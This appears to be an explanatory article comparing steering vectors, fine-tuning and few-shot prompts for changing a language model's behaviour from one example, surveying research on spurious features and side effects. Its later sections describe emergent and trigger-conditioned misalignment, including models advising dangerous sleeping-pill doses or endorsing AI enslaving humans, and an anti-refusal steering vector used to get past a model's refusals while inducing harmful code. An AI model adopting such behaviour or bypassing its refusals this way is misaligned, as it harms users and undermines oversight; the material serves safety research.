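# What a language model learns from a single example of a behaviour: steering vectors, fine-tuning and few-shot prompts compared

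## What one example can and cannot specify

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads a passage as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text, then train it further to behave as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. People who want it to behave differently after that usually adapt it with examples of the behaviour they want, often thousands of them. Several research groups have tried to change a model's behaviour with just one example.

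A single example is often enough to change a model's behaviour, but it is harder to establish whether the behaviour has changed in the way the designer intended. The *target behaviour* is what the designer wants the model to do, including where it should and shouldn't do it. A single example shows one situation where the behaviour is wanted and gives very little information about where else it is or isn't wanted.

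### One refusal, four rules

Suppose a designer wants a model to refuse requests that could help someone commit a crime. The one example is a question in French about how to pick a lock, followed by a refusal. Many rules would produce that refusal, and here are four, with made-up probabilities for how strongly the model leans towards each.

| Rule | Before any example | After the French lock question, refused | After a harmless French question, answered |
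|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse questions about picking locks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Refuse anything that may help a crime | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Refuse questions in French | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Refuse everything | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The first column of numbers is the *prior*, which is how strongly the model favours each rule before it sees the example. Bayes' rule updates the priors by multiplying each one by the probability its rule gave to what happened, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. All four rules gave the refusal a probability of 1, so multiplying by it leaves every prior unchanged. The example is evidence against rules outside the table, such as "never refuse", but it doesn't help the model choose among these four.

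We now add a second example, in which a user asks in French how to poach an egg and the model answers normally. This answer has probability one under the lock rule and the crime rule, and probability zero under the other two. Only the first two rules remain, with probabilities 0.50 and 0.30. Dividing each by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.625 and 0.375.

The designer wanted the crime rule, but after two good examples the model still favours the lock rule by five to three, the same odds as at the start. A thousand more recipes in French or copies of the lock question wouldn't change those odds. An example would change them only if the two rules disagreed on it, as they do on a request in English for help with forging a prescription. A model following the crime rule would refuse this request, while one following the lock rule would answer it. An input like this is called a *disambiguation test* when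 it is used after the adaptation to find out which rule the model learned.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) counts the rules that fit a set of observations. With *n* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs for each, there are *k*ⁿ possible rules, and *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ of them still fit after *m* observations. If a model can either refuse or answer each of ten questions, there are 1,024 possible rules. One example leaves 512, and for each of the other nine questions, exactly half of those 512 rules refuse it. A learner that starts with no preference among the rules therefore learns nothing about the other nine questions. To learn anything about them from the example, it needs a prior that favours some rules over others.

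A neural network is in the same position, even though it doesn't keep a list of rules with probabilities. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that a network with more adjustable numbers than data has infinitely many settings that fit its training examples exactly but give different outputs everywhere else. The network's design, the training algorithm, the starting point and the moment when training stops determine which of these settings training produces, and the paper counts all four as priors. For a language model, the starting point is probably the most important of these, since it contains everything the model learned before it was given the example.

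### Three ways to use an example

There are three ways to put the same French refusal into a model, and distinguishing the model's *weights* from its *activations* helps to tell them apart. The weights are numbers the model learns during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the intermediate results the model computes from a particular text, layer by layer, and they exist only while it runs.

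*Steering* changes the activations. At a chosen layer, the operator takes the activation *h*, which is a long list of numbers, and replaces it with

*h* + α*v*

where *v* is the *steering vector*, a fixed direction, and α is the *steering strength*. With α at zero the model is unchanged, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. One recipe for *v* comes from Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on two short texts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. Two texts that differ in the target behaviour in this way form a *contrast pair*. The other common recipe starts from an output that the designer wants and searches for a vector that makes the model produce it, by gradient descent (repeated small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces the error). That gives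 an *optimised steering vector*. The weights stay as they were in both cases.

*Fine-tuning* changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the designer supplies a question and an answer, and each training step adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a question and a way to score answers. The model writes several answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. *Single-example fine-tuning* applies either method to one training item.

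In *few-shot prompting*, the designer puts one or a few examples in the prompt before the real question, and the model infers the pattern as it processes the prompt. This method doesn't change the weights or directly modify the model's internal computation.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the three methods using a landscape, in which fine-tuning reshapes the ground, prompting moves the starting point and steering deflects the path. These differences roughly match how long each change lasts. Examples in a prompt work as long as they remain in the text the model is reading, and a new conversation starts without them. A steering vector works while the operator's software keeps adding it, and the operator can raise or lower α at any time. Fine-tuned weights persist through every conversation until someone restores the old ones or trains the model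 again.

The three methods also differ in how much the current question can limit the change. With a prompt, the model processes the example and the question together, so an example about locks can have little effect on a question about eggs. A steering vector in its simplest form adds the same push whatever the question is, although later layers may respond to it differently. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for everything, so the model has to learn any limit on the new behaviour along with the behaviour itself. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) fits prompts and steering into the Bayesian picture above, with examples in a prompt as evidence and steering as a shift in the prior.

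### How many is one?

"One example" means different things in different experiments. In a prompt, it can mean that the model reads a single example once. A steering vector made from a contrast pair uses two texts, and the second matters as much as the first because the subtraction removes whatever they have in common. If both texts are in French, most of the French should cancel, but if only one is, the difference between the languages goes into the vector.

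In fine-tuning, the model usually sees its one example many times. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, put one odd text into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches, alongside seven ordinary items in each. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, trained on a single refusal for ten passes. OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten examples, so their "one-shot" result for GPT-4.1 is based on ten.

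Reinforcement learning reuses a single example the most. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, copied one maths problem to fill a batch of 128 and had the model write eight answers to each copy. That made 1,024 scored answers per step, and a million after about a thousand steps. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, used 16 answers per copy and 140 steps, or roughly 287,000 answers to one question. They also put the same problems into prompts as single examples, and the model read each one once.

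Repeating an example adds no evidence about which of the four rules in the table above is intended, since the hundredth copy of the French lock question fits all four as well as the first did. Repetition does make the model fit that example more closely, and in reinforcement learning the model also generates a lot of new text and learns from it.

Researchers sometimes search for their one example or have it specially written. In *Safety at One Shot*, an algorithm chose the refusal from 256 candidates by comparing how well each would restore the model's safety without hurting its other skills. Wang and colleagues first trained a model for 500 steps on a pool of 1,209 problems, then ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each had varied during training. Li and colleagues used a similar preliminary run to help select some of their problems from an existing collection, and had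 strong AI models write others to specification. A designer who can run such a search has far more than one example available. The search isn't always essential, since Wang and colleagues found that many problems with a middling or low rank also worked well. But a good result from the best of 256 candidates is weak evidence about what an example picked without a search would do.

### What to check

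The first thing to check in any of these experiments is transfer, meaning whether the behaviour appears on new inputs where the designer wants it. A model that learned the lock rule will refuse every question about locks, in any language, but still help with the forged prescription. It would get a perfect score on a test that contained only lock questions.

The opposite failure is *overgeneralization*, in which the behaviour, or a broader version of it, appears where the designer didn't want it. The poached egg refused in French is a small case. Sun and colleagues describe an odder case, in which a model that had learned one text about the colour vermilion later suggested vermilion as a colour for polluted water.

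Emergent misalignment is a pattern in which a model adapted to one narrow kind of bad behaviour also gives harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions. The best-known case involved far more than one example. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not tell the user about them. The training set held 6,000 examples, according to The Decoder's news report *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. When asked neutral questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, including advice to take dangerous doses of sleeping pills and the opinion that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers.

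All six thousand examples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", so their number alone can't determine which of the two the model learns. Betley and colleagues also ran a version in which the users explicitly asked for insecure code. The model's responses in the training data were the same, but the broad misalignment disappeared. That makes sense if the request removes the evidence for "harm the user", since giving users the insecure code they asked for helps them.

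The model's preference for the broad rule depends on its prior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, traced the effect to existing patterns inside the model that represent a "misaligned persona" and that the narrow data activate. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested the influence of the starting point more directly. It used a model's activations on a set of questions, recorded before fine-tuning, to predict how harmful its answers to each question would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for between 20% and 50% of the variation, leaving at least half to the training data and other factors. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on models from four families and found that the ones that were better aligned to begin with tended to deteriorate more.

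The second check is for *spurious features*, which are properties of the example, such as its topic, language or format, that aren't part of the target behaviour. French is the spurious feature of the lock example. The model might learn too broad a behaviour and refuse everything in French, or too narrow a one and refuse criminal requests in French but help with them in English. The poached egg rules out only the first of these errors.

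Narrowing is harder to notice, because a tester who doesn't know what triggers the behaviour can miss it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced it on purpose in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when they changed the question about a user bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A code-like format also worked as a trigger. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat, the model gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions when told to write its answer as a Python string.

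The third check is for *side behaviours*, which are changes in something other than the target behaviour. For example, a model that now refuses to help with crimes may also have become curt, or worse at arithmetic. Side behaviours seem to be common. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered three models towards each of 67 behaviours and measured the effects on the others. Side effects were widespread and often lopsided, so that steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second while steering towards the second weakened the first. The similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the pattern of side effects.

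*Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, proves that under certain conditions even a small fine-tuning change to the weights alters a model's output on other inputs. If the directions in which the new examples push the weights also affect the output on other inputs, then fitting the examples must change that output. The change grows with the size of the edit and with how much the directions overlap. Taking small steps doesn't help, because the overlap stays the same. The proof assumes a squared-error loss, and the experiments use linear and other simple models, so for language models this is a plausible explanation that nobody has yet confirmed by measurement.

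The designer can choose the strength, α, of a steering vector. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods and found that side effects generally grow along with the intended effect as α increases. A success rate at one value of α therefore means little without a measurement of the side effects at that value.

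## Steering with the difference between two prompts

Activation Addition, the subtraction method of Turner and colleagues, needs only one contrast pair to produce a steering vector. Most later work averages the differences from hundreds of pairs, which makes it possible to estimate how much of a single difference was noise. But averaging does not remove an accidental feature that appears in every pair.

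### From one pair to a steering vector

Activation Addition works on the *residual stream*, a list of numbers that the model holds for each token and that every layer reads and adds to. In GPT-2-XL, the small 2019 model used for most of the early experiments, the list has 1,600 numbers per token. To make this model talk about weddings, the operator does the following:

1. Write two prompts that differ in the wanted property, such as "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly".
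2. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
3. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream as it enters a chosen layer.
4. Subtract the second recording from the first, token by token. If the prompts are several tokens long, this gives a short row of vectors, one for each position.
5. Multiply the result by the steering strength.
6. Run the model on the user's text, add the scaled difference to the first few positions at the same layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

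This method involves no training. The operator tries several layers and strengths to find a good combination. Turner and colleagues usually searched layers 6 to 24 and strengths 3 to 20.

Most of the steering effect comes from what the early layers compute from a word, rather than from the word itself. Turner and colleagues tested whether steering is just a roundabout way of inserting a word into the user's text. They used the pair "Anger" and "Calm", which they normally applied at layer 20. For the test, they took the difference between the two words' *embeddings*, the numbers that represent a token before any layer has processed it, and added that at layer 20 instead. The completions became barely angrier. Activations from just before layer 2 had a larger effect, though still a weaker one than the normal vector. The early layers' processing lets an operator specify a mood with two short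 words, but the operator has no control over what else those layers compute.

### What a single pair achieved

The simplest wedding vector was the activations on "weddings" minus the activations on a blank space. With this vector added at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector was also fairly selective. Turner and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on sentences from 300,000 web documents. Steering lowered perplexity by 12.5% on wedding-related sentences and changed it by less than 1% on the others. Putting the word "weddings" before each sentence lowered perplexity almost as much on the wedding-related sentences but raised it by 13% on the others.

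The pair "Love" and "Hate" had a more modest effect on a newer model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The steered model continued negative film reviews in a positive tone 67% of the time, compared with 42% for the unsteered model. Steering also raised the measure of disfluency from 6.1 to 15.2 and made the continuations less relevant to the reviews. On toxic prompts, it cut the average toxicity score only from 0.114 to 0.108.

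Turner and colleagues say they found these successes by trying various contrast pairs, and for each demonstration they printed the most compelling of three completions. They also listed some failures. "Love" minus a blank space did not soften a sentence beginning "I hate you because", although "Love" minus "Hate" did. Another pair, meant to teach the rule that a special scream should follow every mention of "goose", produced incoherent threats.

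Some of the published successes show how loosely one pair specifies a behaviour. One vector was the difference between the prompt "Bush did 9/11 because" and a blank space. With it, GPT-2-XL completed a sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace with "a secret CIA prison". The completion mentioned neither Bush nor 9/11, so the vector carried over something broader, like a tendency towards conspiracy theories. Another pair contrasted never talking about people getting hurt with talking about it. Given a story in which a rock flies towards a child, the steered model wrote that the rock "was never talked about". This vector carried over the pair's wording along with its meaning, or perhaps instead of it.

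A third pair of prompts placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and in France. When asked where people go to see the tower, the steered model answered with the Vatican, then described the architecture of Rome. This fits the rule "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome", but it fits "talk about Rome" equally well. A question about another Paris landmark, or about London, could help distinguish the two, but the published example doesn't include one.

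### Averaging hundreds of pairs

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, argued that the single-pair method didn't work consistently across behaviours or prompts, and that many varied pairs would give a cleaner vector. Their pairs are multiple-choice questions. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The two texts of the pair are identical except for the answer letter at the end. With *a*(*q*, *y*) for the activations at the letter when the question is *q* and the answer is *y*, the steering vector is

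*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*a*(*q*, *y*₊) − *a*(*q*, *y*₋)]

where the sum runs over *N* questions, *y*₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour and *y*₋ is the other one. Because both texts contain the same question, most of the question's topic and style cancels.

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether a single letter could carry a behaviour like accepting correction by letting the model continue writing after each answer. It typically went on to justify the option it had been given, so the activations at the letter contain some preparation for the behaviour as well as the letter itself. If the wanted answer were always (A), the average would contain a strong "A rather than B" component, so the wanted answer has to be (A) in some examples and (B) in others.

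The method used between 290 and 1,000 pairs for each of seven behaviours and added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, a strength of 1 raised the average probability of the answer that accepts correction from 0.57 to 0.83, and a strength of −1 lowered it to 0.45. For hallucination, a strength of 1 raised the probability from 0.54 to 0.78, and a strength of −1 lowered it to 0.42.

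Other behaviours responded much less well, even with this many pairs. Adding the sycophancy vector, made from 1,000 pairs, lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. The refusal vector, made from 408 pairs, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's probability of choosing the refusing option from 0.74 to 0.89. But when the same model wrote free answers, which GPT-4 scored for refusal on a scale up to 10, the average was 4.62 both with and without the vector. Larger strengths visibly changed some free answers but also made the text worse.

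### How much of one difference is noise

A little algebra shows what averaging can and can't fix. Suppose that each pair *i* gives a difference

*d*ᵢ = μ + εᵢ

where μ is the part that all the pairs share, and εᵢ is whatever is peculiar to pair *i*, such as its topic or choice of words. The εᵢ average out to zero over many pairs, and their mean squared length is *s*². If the pairs are independent, the average of *N* of them is μ plus a leftover noise term with mean squared length *s*²/*N*.

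The *cosine* between two vectors measures how well their directions agree, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so random noise is nearly perpendicular to μ. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the average is then about ‖μ‖² + *s*²/*N*. Dividing the length of μ by the length of the average gives the cosine between them:

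cos ≈ 1 / √(1 + *s*²/(*N*‖μ‖²))

If the noise in a single difference is twice as long as the shared part (*s*² = 4‖μ‖²), the vector from one pair has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with μ. The middle column of the table shows how fast this cosine rises with more pairs.

| Number of pairs | Cosine with the shared part μ | Cosine with the behaviour, if μ also contains an equally strong spurious feature |
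|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

But μ contains everything the pairs have in common, whether or not the designer wanted it there. Suppose a designer writes a hundred pairs for refusal, each with a refusal in French and a helpful answer in English. The difference between French and English is in every pair, so it is part of μ and never averages out. The last column assumes that this language component is as long as the refusal component and perpendicular to it. Going from one pair to a hundred more than doubles the cosine with the refusal direction, but the cosine can't exceed 0.71. A vector made from a million such pairs would still push equally hard towards refusing and towards French.

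How much of a feature remains in the steering vector depends on how consistently the feature lines up with one side of the pair. If the refusal is in French in half of the pairs and the helpful answer is in French in the other half, the two contributions cancel. If the refusal is in French in 90% of the pairs and the helpful answer is in French in the other 10%, 80% of the language component remains.

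A single pair gives only one difference, so nobody can separate μ from ε. Whether the French component of that difference counts as noise or as part of the shared direction depends on pairs the designer hasn't written yet. With a larger set, the number of such features that remain in the shared direction depends on how varied the pairs are.

### What happens as pairs accumulate

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), measured how quickly the average stabilises as pairs are added. Braun used Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters and 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour or personality trait. For each dataset, Braun made a reference vector from 500 pairs, drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times for each size, and computed the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For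 most datasets, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

Another measurement in the thesis lets us compare these curves with the formula. Braun divided the length of each single difference by the length of the averaged vector. This ratio was around 2 in the datasets where steering worked best and more than 4 in those where it worked worst. The squared length of a single difference is about ‖μ‖² + *s*², so a ratio of 2 means that *s*² is about 3‖μ‖², and a ratio of 4 means that it is about 15‖μ‖². The 4‖μ‖² assumed in the table above is therefore close to the value for the datasets where steering worked best.

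With those two values, the formula predicts cosines of 0.99 for the cleaner datasets and 0.93 for the noisier ones at 100 pairs, and 0.99 and 0.95 at 150. These are close to Braun's measurements, which are slightly inflated because Braun drew the subsets from the same 500 pairs that made up the reference. For the noisier datasets, this overlap raises the expected cosine at 150 pairs from 0.95 to about 0.97. For a single pair, the formula predicts only 0.50 in the cleaner datasets and 0.25 in the noisier ones. This is consistent with Braun's plots, where some individual differences in the worst datasets were close to perpendicular to the average.

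A vector can be stable and still steer poorly. Braun made vectors from 250 pairs, easily enough for a stable direction by the measure above, and tested them on 500 new questions per dataset. For about a third of the test questions, steering made the wanted answer less likely relative to the other one. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. More pairs wouldn't help much, because the average was already close to its limit.

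Agreement between the differences was a better predictor of steering's success than their number. In datasets where the single differences pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and backfired less often. A designer can compute this agreement before steering, but needs more than one pair to do so.

Noise also limits how strongly an operator can steer. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, made steering vectors for 50 behaviours in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They varied the number of contrasting examples and the steering strength together. Vectors made from few examples worked best at low strengths. Vectors made from more examples kept improving as the strength rose, and the text broke down at a higher strength. The evidence is thin, since the published plot covers only one behaviour, a "vegan" persona.

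The formula gives a reason to expect the same elsewhere. At strength α, the leftover noise has a length of about α*s*/√*N*, so an operator with 100 pairs can use ten times the strength of an operator with one pair before adding the same amount of noise. But part of the effect may be due to vector length. Noise makes a vector longer, and in the worked example the vector from one pair is about 2.2 times as long as the vector from 100. Bas and Novak did see the differences shrink as they added examples. Unless the operator rescales the vectors to the same length, a strength of 5 is a much bigger push with the single-pair vector.

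### Features that averaging keeps

Braun's thesis also shows how much of a steering vector can come from the format of its examples. The standard format added an answer letter to the question, as Panickssery and colleagues had done. Braun tried six others, some of which put before the question an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples of it, or both. For the same behaviour, vectors from different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. A cosine of 0.07 means that two vectors are almost perpendicular, even though each is an average over 250 pairs.

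Some of the new formats converged very quickly. With an instruction and no answer letter, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the reference in most datasets. By that measure the vectors were far better than those from the standard format, but they steered no better, and no format clearly beat the rest. The instructions hardly change from one pair to the next, so the quick convergence probably comes largely from the repeated template text.

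Mixing the answer letters doesn't remove every effect of the letters either. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 datasets with Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. They randomised which letter went with the wanted answer, and did the same for "Yes" and "No" where a dataset used those. This should have cancelled any fixed preference for one letter out of the vector, but the vectors still worked better for one letter than for the other, and the favoured letter varied between datasets. Steering was more effective when the wanted answer was (B) in a dataset about accepting correction, and when it was (A) in one about self-awareness.

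The derivation describes what is in the vector, but the vector's effect also depends on the text it is applied to. Balanced pairs can cancel the answer letter in the vector, but later layers may still respond differently when the answer is (A). These accidental factors explained a large part of the variation between questions in some datasets and left most of it unexplained in others. In several datasets, the vector steered almost half of the questions the wrong way.

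Tan and colleagues also tested vectors made with a plain prompt on prompts with added instructions, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Vectors that worked well with the plain prompt mostly worked well with the added instructions too, with a rank correlation across datasets of 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5. On average, the effect was weaker with the added instructions, and for a few behaviours it mostly disappeared. Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both prompts. This is a problem for designers, who usually want a steering vector because the model doesn't yet behave as they want.

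A more direct test is to plant a spurious feature. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues did this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). They took ten concepts from AxBench, a standard test of steering, and sorted the instructions in the examples into five groups by topic. They then built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group.

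With the skewed set, the steering score fell 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. This score combines how well the text expresses the concept, how fluent it is and whether it follows the instruction. The steering vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the planted topic's direction, so it mostly represented the topic, and its cosine with any perpendicular direction could be at most 0.53. When Xenos and colleagues used their knowledge of the planted topic to delete its direction, the score recovered to 0.583. The topic had therefore caused the drop, and the signal for the concept was still present.

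These figures come from a slightly different method, which subtracts the average of all the concepts' activations instead of the activations for a matched opposite. In a matched pair, both texts respond to the same instruction, so the effect of a skewed choice of instructions should mostly cancel. The experiment is therefore better evidence about features that differ systematically between the two sides of a pair, such as the French refusals, than about pairs that all concern one topic.

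Xenos and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no labels for the topic. It compares examples of the target concept with examples of all the other concepts, and finds the directions in which the target's activations are more spread out than the others'. It then keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along those directions. With the skewed set, this vector scored 0.543, or 88% of its score with the balanced set, and its cosine with the topic was 0.07. However, the remedy needs many examples of other concepts to estimate ordinary variation, so someone with only one contrast pair can't use it.

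### Side behaviours that survive averaging

A vector can cause side behaviours even when its examples have no accidental features. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* has the most thorough measurements of this, covering 67 behaviours that range from conciseness to detecting harmful intent. For each behaviour, the study made a vector from the difference between the average activations on prompts that express the behaviour and on prompts that suppress it. It kept only the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were made for, which left 52 for each of two Gemma 3 models from Google and 47 for Qwen 2.5.

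The study then ran each vector at five strengths on up to 96 prompts, including coding requests, messages from angry customers and borderline-harmful questions. Another model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. The slope of each score against steering strength shows how much steering one behaviour changes another. The slopes form a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. The strengths stayed within the range where the text remained coherent, so the side effects aren't just a result of incoherent output.

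Steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others, as between 33% and 50% of the off-target entries were statistically significant. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the usable range of strengths, and the largest exceeded one point. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects don't come from disturbing the model in general. In the smallest model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9.

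A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. At one end, answers showed more initiative and had longer explanations, and at the other they were terse. Steering towards almost any behaviour on the list is therefore likely to make the answers more or less elaborate as well. The matrices can't show whether this pattern comes from the contrasting prompts or arises in the later layers. If the prompts for most behaviours also happened to call for fuller answers, elaboration would be part of μ for most of the vectors, and adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

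The lopsided effects make it harder to predict side behaviours from the vectors themselves. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Between 18% and 26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict these opposite effects.

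That helps explain the 23% ceiling on what similarity between vectors could account for. The study also found no evidence that a vector with a low cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction will leave refusals intact, although this is a common safety check. The study's own forecasting method worked better. It estimates how a push at one layer will have changed four or five layers later, then reads off the effect on each behaviour at that later layer. For side effects it predicted would be large, the method got the direction of the change right in 68% to 78% of cases.

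### Steering against simply asking

A designer who can describe a behaviour could also ask the model for it in a prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compared 23 methods on two versions of Google's Gemma 2, using 500 concepts and, for nearly all the methods, 72 contrast pairs per concept. In its main prompting baseline, a language model wrote a short text from the concept's name, and this text went before the user's instruction. The evaluation measured how clearly the answers expressed the concept and how much fluency, general ability, safety and truthfulness declined.

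Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt also did more damage overall. One of the strongest methods raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered the normalised side-effect measures by an average of 0.12. Trained methods, including optimised steering vectors, tended to do better than plain differences of averages. On prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, steering often still worked, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

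The result depends on which side effects are included in the total and how they are weighted, and it covers only two small models from one family. Other comparisons are more favourable to steering, at least for some kinds of behaviour. Xenos and colleagues also tested the larger of these two models, using a plainer prompt that just told it to focus on the concept. On the AxBench concepts, the prompt scored 1.03 and a plain averaged difference scored 0.48. The averaged difference scored higher than the prompt for personality traits, by 77.2 to 70.4, and slightly higher for emotions, by 78.9 to 76.7. The trait and emotion comparisons only required fluency and relevance to stay above a threshold, and did not count any loss of ability or safety.

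Bas and Novak found a similar split. Steering matched a prompt on personality traits, with scores of 90.8 and 87.9, but fell far behind on imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, with 51.4 against 89.1. Their explanation is that a steering vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has, but is bad at supplying the specific knowledge a role requires. Steered answers were also less relevant to the question, averaging 44 out of 100 against about 80 with prompts, although the steering average may include strengths that were too high to be useful.

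In all these comparisons the prompt described the behaviour, which gives the model much more direct information than an example does. Panickssery and colleagues considered using worked examples as their baseline prompt, but chose a written instruction because the examples had changed the model's behaviour less in their first experiments. They also found that adding a steering vector can increase the effect of a prompt. In the larger Llama 2 model, an instruction to accept correction raised the probability of the accepting answer from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93.

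## A steering vector trained on one piece of harmful code

Gradient descent can optimise a steering vector using one prompt and one target output, without a contrast pair. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky (2025) trained such vectors on single pieces of harmful code, then tested them on questions unrelated to code. The steered model's answers included surveillance plans and dinner invitations to Hitler.

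Betley and colleagues had recently produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on thousands of examples of insecure code, and Dunefsky wanted to know whether one example and one vector could do the same. The answer matters for safety work because developers could suppress every kind of misalignment at once if a model represents them all along one direction that is easy to find. But if insecure code, hostility to humans and power-seeking each have their own representation, developers have to find each one and can't be sure they have found them all.

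### Aiming for a set probability

Dunefsky used Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a model specialised for programming. The prompt contained a user's request for a Python web server and the first part of a harmless answer. Dunefsky trained four vectors, each on a different harmful continuation of that answer. One continuation deletes the server's files, one sends a file of account information to a visitor, and the other two let an outsider run commands on the server.

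The model often refused to answer when one of these vectors was added. Dunefsky therefore trained another vector on a harmful request, to make the opening words of a willing reply more likely, and added this *anti-refusal vector* alongside each of the four. The "one-shot" results depend on this second vector and its own training prompt, as well as on the piece of code.

The usual way to train such a vector is to make the chosen text as likely as possible. Dunefsky aimed for a set probability instead. The first step was to tell the unsteered model explicitly to write harmful code and measure the probability it gave to the snippet. Dunefsky then trained the vector on a prompt that asked for harmless code, using the loss

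*L*(*v*) = [log *P*(*y* | harmless prompt, *v*) − 0.75 log *P*(*y* | harmful prompt)]²

where *y* is the harmful snippet, the first probability comes from the steered model and the second from the unsteered one. The usual loss, −log *P*, keeps falling until the snippet is certain. This one reaches its minimum when the first logarithm equals 0.75 times the second, and it rises again if the vector overshoots.

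The target probability is very low. Dunefsky put the probability of the file-deleting command, under an explicit instruction to write malicious code, at about 10⁻¹⁰. It is so small because the model could write many other harmful snippets, put them in many other places, or ignore the instruction after a long stretch of harmless code. Multiplying a log probability by 0.75 is the same as raising the probability to the power of 0.75, so the target is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. A vector that hits this target makes the snippet about 300 times more likely than the explicit instruction did, but the steered model would still write it only once in about 30 million attempts.

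Setting a low target probability for the snippet may limit memorization. A vector has to encode the snippet's wording and where the harmless code should stop to make that exact snippet nearly certain. It could reach a low target without most of that detail by making all harmful code somewhat more likely. Dunefsky found that the procedure encouraged harmful behaviour in general without promoting the one snippet too much.

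Dunefsky also chose this procedure after trying various settings, because it seemed to cause the most emergent misalignment. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one example can cause emergent misalignment with a suitable procedure, but weak evidence about what an ordinary procedure would do.

### Answers to unrelated questions

Dunefsky tested the vectors on the eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues used, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The steered model answered each question 150 to 200 times. Llama 3.1 70B then scored every answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment and once for coherence. Dunefsky discarded refusals and answers with a coherence score below 50.

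Each of the four vectors made the model far more likely to give answers with low alignment scores. The anti-refusal vector by itself caused much less misalignment. Dunefsky plotted the whole distribution of scores, whereas Betley and colleagues counted the answers below a cut-off, so there is no percentage to compare with their 20% for GPT-4o.

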